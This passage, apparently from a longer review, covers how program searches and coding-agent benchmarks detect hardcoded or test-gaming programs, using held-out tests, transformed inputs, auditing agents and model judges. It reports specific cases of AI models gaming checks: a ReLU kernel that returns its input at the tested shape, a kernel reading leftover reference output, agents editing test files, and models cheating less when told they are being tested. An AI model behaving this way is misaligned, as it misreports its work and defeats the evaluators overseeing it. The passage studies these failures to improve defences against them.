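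Boldi, Bao and colleagues (2023), in *Untangling the Effects of Down-Sampling and Selection in Genetic Programming*, tested down-sampling on six programming problems with 50 runs each. Every program ran on 10 of 200 training cases, and one that passed all 10 also had to pass the full 200 before the run could stop. A run succeeded if its final program also passed 1,000 held-out tests. With the same number of program executions, down-sampling raised the number of successful runs from 71 to 154 out of 300. It also raised successes from 16 to 118 with tournament selection, which picks the best scorer from a random group.

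These gains seem to come mainly from a larger search, since testing each program takes a twentieth as much computation. They are weak evidence about hardcoding, because the cases came from a fixed pool and a table of 200 stored answers would still have passed the training tests. *Informed Down-Sampled Lexicase Selection* (2023) notes that a random sample can also leave out an important case for several generations. Boldi and colleagues therefore tried samples of cases that different programs solved, which raised the lexicase total to 201.

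### How many inputs each candidate needs

With a fixed budget, testing each candidate on more inputs means testing fewer candidates. *ADAEVA* (Nguyen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured this trade-off in searches where language models wrote heuristics for packing bins, planning routes, scheduling jobs and minimising mathematical functions. Each candidate ran on one problem instance, or on a quarter, half or all of the pool.

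They compared these fixed amounts with two adaptive methods, which start every candidate on five instances and give more instances to those that do well. Successive halving drops a set fraction of the candidates at each stage. Racing adds one instance at a time and drops a candidate only when a statistical test finds it worse than its competitors. Both methods compare candidates on the same instances.

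The researchers ranked the six strategies by how well their heuristics did on held-out problems, many of them larger or from a different source. Averages of the published ranks, where 1 is best and 6 is worst, are:

| Instances per candidate | All 14 settings | Bin packing | Function minimisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 4.4 | 2.9 | 5.9 |
| A quarter of the pool | 3.2 | 3.0 | 3.9 |
| Half of the pool | 3.4 | 3.6 | 4.2 |
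| The whole pool | 4.6 | 4.6 | 3.2 |
| Successive halving | 2.8 | 3.2 | 2.0 |
| Racing | 2.6 | 3.7 | 1.8 |

The best fixed number of instances per candidate depended on how consistent the rankings were across instances. In bin packing, a sample of candidates ranked in the same order on every instance, so testing on more than one wasted computation. In function minimisation, results varied much more between instances, and testing on only one often favoured the wrong candidate. The adaptive methods did well overall because they adjusted the number of instances to the problem. Racing used an average of 7 instances per candidate for bin packing and 23 for function minimisation. However, the budget counted only test runs, not the language model calls needed to write the additional candidates.

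*RLDISCOVER* (2026) uses a simpler staged scheme in a search for reinforcement learning algorithms. Each candidate first gets a short training run with one seed. Promising ones get a longer run with two seeds, and finalists get three seeds, which takes 4–10 hours on a graphics processor. Three seeds may still be too few to tell close finalists apart, but giving every candidate that much computation would mean testing far fewer candidates.

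Nguyen and colleagues drew all their search instances from a fixed pool, so their results do not measure protection against hardcoding. A search could combine racing with a new pool in each generation, but it would have to rerun the surviving parents on each new pool. The published method saves that computation by reusing the parents' earlier results.

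## Choosing inputs on which shortcuts fail

A new test input exposes a shortcut only if it differs from the old inputs in the way the shortcut exploits. KernelBench, the public collection of kernel-writing tasks, uses random inputs, but its standard tests draw every number from between 0 and 1. A program that fails only on negative numbers will therefore pass no matter how many of these tests the evaluator runs.

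### The ReLU kernel

One KernelBench task is to write a fast version of ReLU, the function that replaces negative numbers with zero. The test array has 4,096 rows and 393,216 columns, or about 1.6 billion numbers, and ReLU leaves all of them unchanged because none is negative. GPT-5.5 wrote a kernel that works like this:

```python
def relu(x):
    if x.shape == (4096, 393216): return x
    return real_relu(x)
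```

The kernel returns its input unchanged at the tested shape and runs a real ReLU kernel only at other shapes. It passed the standard tests, and Zhang and colleagues measured a 374-fold speed-up, the largest in the benchmark.

The standard KernelBench prompt includes the code that generates the inputs, so the model could read both the shape and the range of the numbers. Zhang and colleagues regard the shape check as a sign of deliberate cheating, and think the genuine kernel was included to pass tests at other shapes. Testing on arrays of other sizes would not expose the shortcut, but an input of the original size with a single negative number would.

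### Four input distributions

KernelBench-Verified, the stricter test that Zhang and colleagues built in response, runs every kernel on four versions of the same random inputs:

| Version | Each number multiplied by | Faults it can expose |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | Ordinary errors |
| Enlarged | 3 | Overflow in exponentials, rounding errors that grow with the size of the numbers |
| Reduced | 0.01 | Underflow in logarithms, division by a variance close to zero |
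| Negated | −1 | Code that is right only for positive numbers |

A kernel has to pass on all four versions. The evaluator changes only floating-point arrays, keeps their shapes fixed, and measures speed only on the original version.

The negated inputs exposed the most failures, including the ReLU kernel's. The enlarged and reduced inputs mostly exposed numerical mistakes. For example, one GPT-5.5 kernel calculated a variance as the mean of the squares minus the square of the mean. This formula saves a pass through the data, but it can subtract two nearly equal numbers, leaving mostly rounding error. The kernel's output was off by less than 0.0001 on the original inputs, but by as much as 0.236 on the enlarged ones and 0.089 on the reduced ones.

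If the original numbers are all positive, none of the four versions mixes positive and negative numbers in the same array. A ReLU kernel could still pass all four tests by checking one number and returning the whole input if it is positive, or zeros if it is negative. Arrays with random signs would expose this shortcut. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a model could anticipate fixed transformations like theirs, especially in a search that reports which version a kernel failed on.

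### How much the hidden tests changed

Zhang and colleagues tested seven models on KernelBench's 250 problems. The models were GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3 Flash, and Moonshot's Kimi K2.6. The problems are 100 single operations (Level 1), 100 chains of operations (Level 2) and 50 complete neural networks (Level 3). Each model wrote five kernels per problem, and the fastest correct one counted.

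In a change unrelated to hardcoding, the researchers also let the standard implementation that serves as the speed baseline use a faster hardware mode for matrix multiplication. At Level 1, the hidden tests alone reduced GPT-5.5's average speed-up by 15%, from 1.37 to 1.17, and the faster baseline then lowered it to 0.90. At Level 2, the faster baseline caused nearly all of the fall, lowering the average from 1.67 to 0.88, and adding the hidden tests lowered it by only another 3%, to 0.85.

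Hidden tests matter more at Level 1 because it contains many simple functions, such as ReLU, that a kernel can easily avoid computing. On 26 of the 100 Level 1 problems, at least one model produced a kernel that passed the original tests but failed the hidden ones. This also happened on seven Level 2 problems and two Level 3 problems. These counts include numerical mistakes as well as shortcuts.

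The ReLU kernel alone accounts for more than a third of the total drop in the Level 1 average. That average is a geometric mean over about 100 problems, and 374 to the power of 1/100 is 1.06, so replacing the kernel with one that only matched the standard implementation would lower the average by about 6%.

GPT-5.5 still had at least one correct kernel for 99 of the 100 Level 1 problems under the hidden tests. This is encouraging for program search because better inputs can lead the search to a correct program the proposer has already written.

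Some wrong kernels still passed the hidden tests. Two language models examined the 453 kernels that passed and beat the faster baseline. Both models flagged six, of which Zhang and colleagues judged four to be hacks, including the √32 shortcut and the running product that stops at zero. The true number of wrong kernels is probably higher, because eight that only one model flagged contain incorrect algebra whose results happened to stay within the tolerance.

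### Outputs that hardly depend on the input

Another of the four hacks shows a weakness that scaling and negation cannot fix. The task is to calculate the average error over a 32,768 by 32,768 table of predictions, where each column has its own target of +1 or −1. Kimi K2.6 wrote a kernel that uses the target belonging to the row instead. The kernel was 8.3 times as fast as the standard implementation but wrong in general, though using the wrong target may simply have been a mistake.

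The kernel passed because the predictions were independent random numbers. The average error over a billion of them is almost the same however the kernel matches predictions to targets. Multiplying every number by 3 or −1 does not change this, but using inputs with a pattern would. If half the targets are +1, and every prediction is 1 in those columns and 0 in the others, the correct average error is 0.5, but the kernel would return 1.

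More generally, averages over many random numbers make poor test answers because they are predictable. If a program has to return the mean squared difference between two lists of a million random numbers from 0 to 1, the answer is nearly always within 0.001 of 1/6, so a program that ignores both lists and returns 1/6 will pass a test with that tolerance. Drawing new lists does not help, because the answer will still be close to 1/6.

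In *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, Lange, Sun and colleagues (2025) drew new random inputs for the 200 tasks in the first two levels of an earlier version of KernelBench. In 22 tasks, the output changed by less than 0.01. Several were loss functions, which average an error over a large array, and another was softmax. For 10,000 numbers between 0 and 1, softmax gives outputs of at most about 0.00016, so a program that returns only zeros would be within a tolerance of 0.001.

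In some tasks, the output does not depend on the input. One chain of operations applied softmax to a single number, which always gives 1. A kernel that hardcoded the 1 got a 124-fold speed-up. Zhang and colleagues found three Level 2 problems whose answer is always zero. GPT-5.5 identified this and returned zeros, with speed-ups of up to 235-fold. These kernels are correct for every input, so no test can reject them, and the only remedy is to change or remove the task. Zhang and colleagues found the three problems by running each reference program with three random seeds on all four input versions and looking for outputs that never changed, and then excluded them. A search could run the same check before evaluating any candidates.

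When Lange and colleagues dropped every task they considered flawed, the average speed-up from their own search system fell from 3.13 to 1.49. Most of the dropped tasks had an inefficient standard implementation that was easy to beat, so insensitive outputs can explain only part of this fall.

### Varying shapes, layouts and weights

Tests that vary only the numbers miss a different group of faulty kernels. Lange and several of the same colleagues had earlier built the AI CUDA Engineer, Sakana AI's system for searching for fast kernels on KernelBench. Some of its speed-ups were false. One kernel got the right answer by reading the reference program's output, which the evaluator had left in memory.

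Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, re-examined the system's kernels and found that KernelBench had overestimated the share of correct ones by 31 percentage points. KernelBench's tests drew new values but never changed an array's shape or its layout in memory. A kernel written for a table stored row by row, for instance, reads the wrong numbers if the table is stored column by column. Whether a failure at a new shape should count against a kernel depends on the kernel's intended use.

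Zhu and colleagues recommend testing with inputs that cover edge cases, data types, memory layouts and ranges of values, and checking that the inputs affect the output. They point out that random negative numbers are useless for testing a ReLU kernel. A kernel that always returns zero would pass such a test. Using only positive numbers has a similar problem, because a kernel that returns its input unchanged would pass.

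Lange and colleagues built the benchmark robust-kbench in response to the problems in KernelBench. It tests each kernel with several input configurations and several sets of starting values for a network's weights. This should catch kernels that work only in special cases, such as when certain weights are zero. The fall from 3.13 to 1.49 came from removing tasks, so it does not measure the effect of these tests. The researchers also timed some finished kernels on shapes that the search had not used. Kernels for two simple operations lost speed, while those for a block of the image-recognition network ResNet kept their advantage.

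An evaluator that varies both values and shapes must also test new values at the original shape. The ReLU kernel fails only on negative numbers at that shape. If the generator always chose a new shape, the kernel would run its genuine code every time, whatever the values, and the shortcut would go undetected.

### Enlarging a weak test suite

Many programming tasks already have a test suite, so the remaining choice is which inputs to add. In 2022, Li and colleagues added tests to AlphaCode's problem collection, and far fewer of the programs that passed were wrong, as described earlier. In 2023, EvalPlus added many generated tests to HumanEval, a widely used collection of short programming problems.

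More recently, Xie, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors*, gave coding agents a contest problem and one correct solution, and had them write up to 50 difficult inputs. The agents did not see the official tests or the programs being tested. The researchers then ran the inputs on 20,375 programs, covering 106 problems, that the contest site AtCoder had accepted as correct.

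Three checks were meant to ensure that a failure was the program's fault. Eight accepted solutions had to agree on the right output. Slow but simple brute-force programs resolved disagreements. A separate validator, written from the problem statement alone, rejected inputs that broke the problem's rules. For example, if the statement specifies a network without loops, a correct program may fail on a network with a loop.

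Inputs from OpenAI's Codex exposed 589 faulty programs, or 2.9% of the accepted ones, across 74 problems. Five agents together exposed 906. Another 1,094 programs failed only on illegal inputs, so without the rule check the list would have been more than twice as long. Agreement among solutions was not foolproof. In 125 cases, nearly all from a single problem, a vote among a larger sample of accepted programs favoured the program that Codex's inputs had seemed to refute.

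The new inputs complement the official tests but do not replace them. When the researchers reran the official tests on 26,682 programs that AtCoder had rejected, the tests caught 93.6% of them, while the agents' inputs caught between 91.9% and 93.2%. The same number of simple random inputs caught about 11 percentage points fewer than the official tests. Codex's inputs missed 1,136 rejected programs that the official tests caught.

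Xie and colleagues also compared ways of generating tests on 41 recent problems from another contest site, Codeforces. Fifty inputs from Claude Code caught 95% of the known faulty programs, compared with 81% for CodeContests+, the best of the earlier methods. AlphaCode's method and one modelled on EvalPlus did worse. A program counted as faulty only if at least one method exposed it, so the percentages compare the methods but do not show how many faults exist.

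The agents seem to do better because their inputs differ more from one another. In a third set of problems, the first random input caught more faulty programs than the first agent input, but later random inputs added little. Towards the end of the sequence, each agent input added nearly six times as much as a random one.

These experiments mostly concern ordinary bugs, because the contestants could not read the official tests. In a program search, enlarging the test suite leaves fewer wrong programs with a perfect score, but a proposer that can read the tests can still hardcode the extra answers.

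### Searching for the worst input

An evaluator can also search for inputs on which the current best program does badly. Liu, Figalli and colleagues (2026), in *RAISE*, added such a search to a loop in which a language model writes heuristics, or rules of thumb. One of their tasks is online bin packing, in which items arrive one at a time and the program must immediately put each one in a bin. The search starts with five training instances and then repeats these steps:

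1. Let the language model write and revise heuristics for five generations, scoring each one on the current set of instances.
2. Take the best heuristic and generate candidate instances. Each is described by 18 numbers, which control a mixture of nine patterns of item sizes, such as mostly small or mostly large.
3. If a candidate is too different from every training instance, move it back towards the nearest one.
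4. Combine and mutate the candidates for four generations, keeping those on which the heuristic performs worst.
5. Add the worst instance to the set, score all stored heuristics again and return to step 1.

Steps 2 to 4 use no language model, which keeps them cheap. The goal is a heuristic *h* with the best worst-case result:

*h*\* = arg max<sub>*h*</sub> min<sub>*s*′ ∈ *B*(*S*, *ε*)</sub> eval(*h*, *s*′)

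Here *S* is the set of training instances, and *B*(*S*, *ε*) contains every instance within distance *ε* of at least one of them. The distance is the average absolute difference between the numbers that describe two instances. In practice, Liu and colleagues score heuristics by their mean result over the instances found so far, because using the worst result let a single odd instance dominate the selection.

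They tested the finished heuristics on 60 bin-packing datasets whose item sizes followed different distributions from the training data, and measured waste, the percentage of bins used beyond a theoretical minimum. The full method averaged 1.95% waste, compared with 3.60% without the search for hard instances. But Best Fit, a classic rule that puts each item in the fullest bin with enough room, averaged 2.10%. Most of the benefit therefore came from preventing harm from overfitting, and the full method improved only slightly on a rule that needs no search. On job scheduling and vehicle routing, the method differed from the best competing search by less than 1%.

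The results also depend on *ε*. In one group of bin-packing tests, four values of *ε* gave average waste between 1.67% and 2.86%. The main comparison uses the value that did best in those tests, which may have favoured the method. It is unclear how much the distance limit matters. Removing the distance check raised the overall average only to 2.01%, but skipping the step that moves distant candidates back raised it to 5.96%, which is worse than not searching for hard instances.

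A heuristic that stored good packings for the five training instances would lose its advantage once the search added new instances. A branch that depends on one exact value is harder to find this way, because the search looks for instances on which performance gradually worsens, and such a branch may have no effect on performance until an input matches or stops matching that value. The method also varies only item sizes, so it cannot expose a shortcut that depends on something else.

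### Testing a suspected special case

Someone who reads the code can find a narrow branch directly. If a prime-number function has a special case for *n* = 10, the obvious next test is *n* = 11. A general program returns 31, whereas the hardcoded one from earlier returns 2. The branch alone is weak evidence of hardcoding, but a small change to the input shows whether the program works without it.

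*TESTJACK* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that automates a broader version of this idea, writing new tests for each program that has already passed a benchmark's tests. An auditing agent first sets up three copies of the project: one with the submitted code, one with a trusted solution and one with neither. It lists the requirements in the task description and marks those that the existing tests do not cover. It then reads the submitted code, looking for hardcoded outputs, special cases for tested inputs and branches that the tests never reach.

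For each suspected fault, the agent writes a test that the submission fails and the trusted solution passes. A second agent discards any test that checks for something the task description does not require. This prevents the system from rejecting a program merely because it differs from the trusted solution.

Changing a test input slightly can be enough to expose a shortcut. One submission added stepped slices to a scripting language, and the existing tests assigned new values to a slice from a separate list. The submission copied the values one at a time. If a program assigns a list to its own reversed slice, this overwrites some values before copying them, so [1, 2, 3] becomes [1, 2, 1] instead of [3, 2, 1]. The code worked on the tested inputs only because they all used a separate list, even though it had no special case for them.

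Sometimes the oracle has to change as well as the inputs. In another task, a compressed file had to be smaller than an earlier one, and the existing test compared only their lengths. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote code that cut the new file to one byte less than the earlier one if it was too long. The resulting file was short enough but no longer valid. New inputs would not reveal this unless the test also tried to decompress the result.

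Across five benchmarks, Yao and colleagues found that 1,545 of 4,487 passing submissions (34.4%) violated a requirement. The rate was 7.6% on SWE-bench Verified and 43.5% on DeepSWE, whose tests were written specifically to catch such violations. These figures include overlooked requirements as well as hardcoding, so they do not measure how common hardcoding is.

Reading the submissions made a large difference. On three of the benchmarks, Yao and colleagues also tried SWE-ABS, an existing method that strengthens a test suite before anyone has submitted a program. It caught 9.9% of the submissions that the full audit rejected. A reduced version of their system, which audits a few submissions per task and runs the resulting tests on all the others, caught 72.4%. The comparison favours their system because its own full audit is the standard. Only about half of the submissions that either method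 rejected had also failed the full audit, so both may reject many acceptable programs.

Cost limits how often a search can use such an audit. The cheaper version cost $4,037 for 2,931 submissions and saved about 85%, so the full audit would cost roughly $9 per submission. That is too much for thousands of candidates but affordable for the few that would replace the current best program. The search also needs a trusted solution, which can be a slow reference program. If the proposer can read the new test, it may add another special case, and the auditor will have to change the input again.

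## Held-out tests for software written by coding agents

Held-out tests come too late to improve a search, but they can show the user not to trust the program it returns. Two groups that tried them on coding agents reached different conclusions. Zhao and colleagues, who reported the C compiler that looked up its answers, found that many programs did far worse on held-out tests than on visible ones. Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2026) found in *EvilGenie* that held-out tests revealed little beyond what a language model could find by reading the code. Much of the disagreement arises because the groups held out different kinds of test.

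### The design of SpecBench

SpecBench, a benchmark by Zhao and colleagues, has 30 programming tasks, with reference solutions of about 1,500 to 110,000 lines. Each task comes with a written specification, unfinished starter code and two test suites, one visible (59 tests on average) and one held out (93 on average).

As in the database task described earlier, each visible test checks one feature, while a held-out test combines several as a real user might. The specification given to the agent requires the finished system to handle such combinations. The reference solution passes both suites, so the tests do not contradict each other.

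The researchers measure the gap between the two pass rates:

Δ = *s*<sub>visible</sub> − *s*<sub>held-out</sub>

They treat a positive gap as reward hacking, on the grounds that a program that meets the specification would pass both suites.

The experiments consisted of about 2,000 runs with three coding agents. Codex used OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Codex, Claude Code used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and the open-source agent OpenCode used several other models, including versions of DeepSeek, Kimi and Qwen. Most programs passed nearly all of the visible tests, so scores on those tests differed little between good and bad programs.

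### What affects the gap

The gap grows with program size. The worst gap was 21 percentage points on tasks whose reference solution has fewer than 10,000 lines, and 100 points on tasks where it has more than 25,000. The paper's abstract gives an increase of 28 points for every tenfold increase in code size, while the main text gives 27.

This slope describes the 90th percentile, the gap that only one run in ten exceeds, rather than a typical run. Code size accounts for only about a fifth of the variation (*R*² = 0.21). Only eight tasks have more than 25,000 lines, so one or two unusual ones, such as the C compiler, could change the slope considerably.

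Stronger models had smaller gaps between their visible and held-out scores. Zhao and colleagues ranked the models by their scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects. All the models had similar visible scores, but the weaker ones did much worse on the held-out tests. A developer who switched to a cheaper model and looked only at the visible tests would not notice the drop in held-out performance.

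Longer searches did not close the gap. Its average over the middle half of runs stayed above zero throughout, and for Codex and Claude Code it rose in the later steps. The 90th percentile stayed high and often rose too. The gap should have shrunk if agents had started with fragile programs and gradually turned them into sound ones.

The gap between the visible and held-out pass rates can grow even while programs improve. It cannot exceed the visible pass rate, so it is small when a program fails most of the visible tests. If a program goes from passing 50% of the visible tests and 40% of the held-out ones to passing 95% and 70%, it is much better, although its gap has widened from 10 points to 25. One has to look at the held-out score itself to find out whether further search is doing harm.

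Zhao and colleagues also compared three search strategies: AIDE's tree search, plain revision, and revision that keeps the best visible score. No strategy was best for every agent. With Codex, AIDE gave the highest held-out score, and keeping the best visible score gave the largest gap. With OpenCode, AIDE gave the largest gap. With Claude Code, the gap was between 43 and 48 points for all three strategies.

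The plain revision loop returns its last version regardless of score, so it does not select among versions. Since its gap with Claude Code was about as large as the others, much of the gap probably arises before any selection, while the agent writes and corrects code against the visible tests. The researchers likewise conclude that the choice of model matters more than the search strategy.

### Showing the agent harder tests

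Programs may fail because the visible tests never combine features, so Zhao and colleagues tried adding visible tests that do. One set of extra tests combined several features, and a further set was about as difficult as the held-out suite. They kept the held-out suite the same throughout.

Adding combined tests cut the gap from 35 points to 9 on the SQL database task, but widened it by 25 points on the C compiler task and hardly changed it on several others. The researchers argue that richer tests help an agent that could already build the missing parts but had no reason to do so. When the combinations are too difficult for the agent, the extra tests only add conflicting demands on code whose parts depend heavily on one another.

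This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for both large changes is weak. The SQL task has only 11 held-out tests, each worth nine points, so the improvement is about three tests. On the compiler task, gaps varied so widely between runs that a 25-point change in the average could be partly due to chance. The experiment does show that adding visible tests does not reliably help, even when the new tests closely resemble the held-out ones.

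### Why the gap is not a hardcoding rate

Apart from the rare deliberate exploits, the faulty programs that Zhao and colleagues inspected either missed edge cases or had features that did not work together. Weaker models produced more programs with the second fault. The researchers say the agent that wrote the faulty database program described earlier was not deliberately cheating, yet they still count the program's whole 65-point gap as reward hacking.

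A gap of this kind can arise even when the tests have no influence on the program. Suppose each feature of a program with no hardcoded outputs works in 95% of the tests that use it, and that failures are independent. A visible test that uses one feature passes 95% of the time. A held-out test that uses five passes 0.95⁵ ≈ 77% of the time, which gives a gap of 18 points. If the held-out tests use ten features, the gap is 35 points. Larger systems have more parts that must work together, so the gap would probably grow with code size even if no agent hardcoded an output. Zhao and colleagues offer a similar explanation for the growth they found.

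SpecBench was also run on a compiler that had been developed without it. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the compiler's 186,000 lines of code under human supervision, using the GCC torture suite, a standard collection of more than 900 C programs, as its tests. The compiler passed 97.8% of SpecBench's visible tests and 83.3% of its held-out tests, a gap of 14.5 points.

Nearly all the failures involved invalid programs, which a compiler should reject. This one accepted a `break` statement outside any loop and a call that passed three arguments to a function with two parameters. The torture suite contains only valid programs, so it had never tested this. Of the 299 held-out tests, 61 use invalid programs, so a compiler that translated every valid program correctly but rejected no invalid ones would have a gap of about 20 points. Zhao and colleagues present the result as reward hacking under human guidance,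 but one would also expect it from a compiler written without reward hacking that lacked checks for invalid programs.

The figure of 14.5 points may be too low for this compiler. Of the 299 held-out tests, 150 come from the torture suite that guided its development, so they were not held out for this compiler. If the compiler passes all 150, as its record on the suite suggests, it passes only about 66% of the other 149.

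A third test suite would make it possible to separate hardcoding from poor design. It would contain new tests of single features, similar to the visible ones but with different inputs:

| Program | Visible tests of single features | New tests of single features | New tests that combine features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Features work separately but not together | Passes | Passes | Fails |
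| Stored answers | Passes | Fails | Fails |

SpecBench has no test suite for the middle column, so its gap is the same for the last two kinds of program. The gap still helps someone who wants to know whether the software works, because a database that cannot combine a join with a filter is of little use, whatever the cause.

### What held-out tests caught in EvilGenie

EvilGenie's held-out tests come from the same pool as the visible ones, so they resemble the missing middle column. Gabor and colleagues took 154 hard programming-contest problems from LiveCodeBench. For each problem, they held out a random 30% of the tests, up to ten, and put the rest in a file the agent could read and edit.

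The agent had ten minutes and no information about the held-out tests. It could easily cheat, for example by writing a program that opened the test file when it ran and copied out the expected answers. Such a program would fail the held-out tests, which the researchers stored in a different file after the agent had finished.

The main experiment used three agents from 2025: Codex with GPT-5, Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4, and Gemini CLI with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers separated hardcoding from what they call heuristic solutions, which take a structured approach but do not solve the whole problem. One such program searched exhaustively for the answer on small inputs and returned 0 for all large ones, because 0 was usually right.

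Nine of the problems were ambiguous, meaning that their tests rejected some correct answers or broke the problem's own rules. On the other 145, the published percentages for the three agents correspond to these numbers of programs:

| Type of submission | Passed all tests | Failed only held-out tests | Failed visible tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest attempt | 258 | 4 | 132 |
| Hardcoded outputs | 0 | 2 | 2 |
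| Heuristic solution | 3 | 3 | 25 |
| Correct program, but the agent changed or deleted test files | 6 | 0 | 0 |

No hardcoded program passed the held-out tests, but failing them was a poor indicator of hardcoding. Of the nine programs that passed every visible test and then failed a held-out one, only two contained hardcoded outputs. Three others were heuristic solutions, and the remaining four were honest attempts, of which three were too slow and one missed an edge case.

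Each of the four genuine programs failed only one held-out test. Requiring two failures to flag a program would have cleared all four, but it might also clear a mostly genuine program that stores answers for a few difficult cases.

The tests also missed faulty programs. Three of Claude's heuristic solutions passed everything because the problem's tests did not cover enough different cases. A program that is wrong on 10% of the inputs in the pool passes all ten extra tests 35% of the time if they are drawn at random. The sample also can't include any kind of input that the pool lacks.

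Some hardcoded programs failed the visible tests before held-out tests could expose them. Claude hardcoded outputs on three of the unambiguous problems but stored only a few answers each time. According to the paper's table, two of these programs failed the visible tests, although its text says all three did. This matters little in a program search, where such programs would probably lose to better ones. But a measurement of how often models hardcode would miss these cases if it counted only programs that passed the visible tests.

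Hardcoding was far more common on the ambiguous problems, where a genuine solution often cannot pass the tests. One problem asks for any pair of numbers with a certain property, but for an input of 1 the tests accept only the pair 20250126 and 1. Across the three agents, 9 of 27 submissions to such problems contained hardcoded outputs. Held-out tests exposed five of these, another failed visible tests, and three passed all tests. Held-out tests drawn from the same faulty pool as the visible tests can share their mistakes, so a special case that copies a wrong rule from the visible tests may pass the held-out tests too.

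### Held-out tests and model judges

Gabor and colleagues also gave language models each problem and its final code, and asked them to classify the program as cheating, heuristic or legitimate. On the unambiguous problems, GPT-5 found every confirmed case of hardcoding but wrongly flagged one legitimate program with an adjustable parameter. GPT-4.1 and the older Claude Sonnet 3.5 made no mistakes.

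Unlike held-out tests, a judge can recognise a list of stored answers even if the program fails the visible tests, and can see that a slow algorithm is a genuine attempt to solve the problem. The held-out tests exposed no hardcoding that the GPT-5 judge had missed on these problems, so the researchers used only a judge when they later tested ten models.

The comparison rests on very few cases. The paper reports 12 instances of cheating among 308 submissions from Codex and Claude Code, and only four were on unambiguous problems. A judge that missed half of all hardcoding would still catch all four about 6% of the time. People reviewed only 27 submissions, mainly those that a judge or an automatic check had flagged. If every method had missed a hardcoded program, the researchers would probably have counted it as honest.

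On the ambiguous problems, the GPT-5 judge missed two cases and raised two false alarms. Both misses involved a problem with an incorrect test. The judge could not see the tests, so code written to pass the incorrect one may have looked like an ordinary mistake.

Judges may also do worse on real software. Contest solutions are short enough to read in full, but many SpecBench programs run to tens of thousands of lines. Zhong and colleagues found that their monitors caught far fewer shortcuts in large bug-fixing tasks than in contest problems. A judge can easily overlook a few special cases in a long program, but the program's length doesn't affect whether it passes a held-out test.

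Held-out tests cost less to run than a judge, and persuasive text inside a program does not affect their results. Gabor and colleagues suggest using them as a first filter and sending only the suspicious programs to a judge. On the unambiguous problems, that would have meant judging nine programs instead of 435. The filter would have missed the hardcoded programs that failed visible tests and the three heuristic solutions that passed every test. A program search could filter its final candidates the same way, then have people or a judge decide whether each failure came from hardcoding, a slow algorithm or an ordinary bug.

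EvilGenie gave each agent one attempt at each problem, rather than generating hundreds of programs and keeping the best, as a program search might. Its low rates of hardcoding are therefore weak evidence of how often a search would select a hardcoded program.

### Cheating rates of released models

Few laboratories publish hardcoding rates based on held-out tests. Gabor and colleagues quote rates from Anthropic, which tested its models on coding tasks chosen because they tend to elicit cheating. Claude Sonnet 4 (May 2025) failed the held-out tests 5% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) failed 1% of the time. Anthropic's automatic classifier flagged 14% of Sonnet 4's runs and 1% of Sonnet 4.5's.

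These figures are hard to interpret because it is unclear whether they are shares of all runs or only of runs that passed the visible tests. In EvilGenie, 4.2% of Sonnet 4's submissions to unambiguous problems passed the visible tests but failed a held-out one, and a third of those were honest attempts. Sonnet 4.5 had no cases of cheating there.

Gabor and colleagues used a model judge to measure cheating and found that it fell with each generation of Anthropic's reasoning models, but they saw no clear trend across all developers. They note that the decline may be misleading, because newer models can solve more of the fixed set of problems without cheating and may still cheat on harder ones.

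The most recent independent figures come from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. It reports how often agents cheated in 25 scenarios. These rates cover much more than hardcoding. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), Gray Swan counts tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and overstepping permitted boundaries. In one example, an agent asked to free up space in a shared cache deleted a large file that another team was using.

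| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The figures for the Claude models and Grok come from a Ukrainian news report on the results, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). The first six models in the table date from September to November 2026.

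A model's cheating rate varies greatly with the tasks. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) used tasks designed to tempt agents into cheating and found average rates of about 10% for Fable 5.2 and 30% for Opus 5.5. Rates are higher still on tasks that can't be passed without cheating. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's own tests, reports that Claude Mythos Preview (spring 2026) cheated on 37.5% of impossible coding problems, and on 20% when its instructions discouraged cheating.

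A model may also cheat less when its input indicates that it is being tested. On one of peralice's tasks, Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs. When the prompt opened with a sentence saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The same sentence only lowered the earlier Fable 5.1's rate from 57% to 53%. peralice describes the work as very tentative, but if the effect is real, published rates could understate how often a model cheats in an ordinary program search.

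Whether an agent cheats depends even more on what it sees of earlier work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 experiments with six frontier models and about 20,000 agents, which could read a shared record of their teammates' submissions. When Vaid told the agents that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, while the record was still empty. Among agents that had seen a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated. Most agents copied a cheat even when the record labelled it as rejected.

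Many program searches show the proposer earlier programs in a similar way. If a hardcoded program scores well, later proposers may copy its method long before anyone runs the held-out tests. Marking the program as rejected would probably not be enough, so the search should remove it from the prompts. Even that may not help with an agent that keeps its memory between tasks. On a new problem with an empty record, 70% of the agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen only an empty record.

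## Held-out tests in kernel and algorithm search

A graphics kernel is usually short enough for a reader to trace a failed held-out test to the lines that caused it, which is rarely possible with the large programs that coding agents write. Gallego traced every such failure in a series of kernel searches and could therefore separate hardcoding from harmless causes, which the gap in SpecBench cannot do.

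### The 22 kernel tasks

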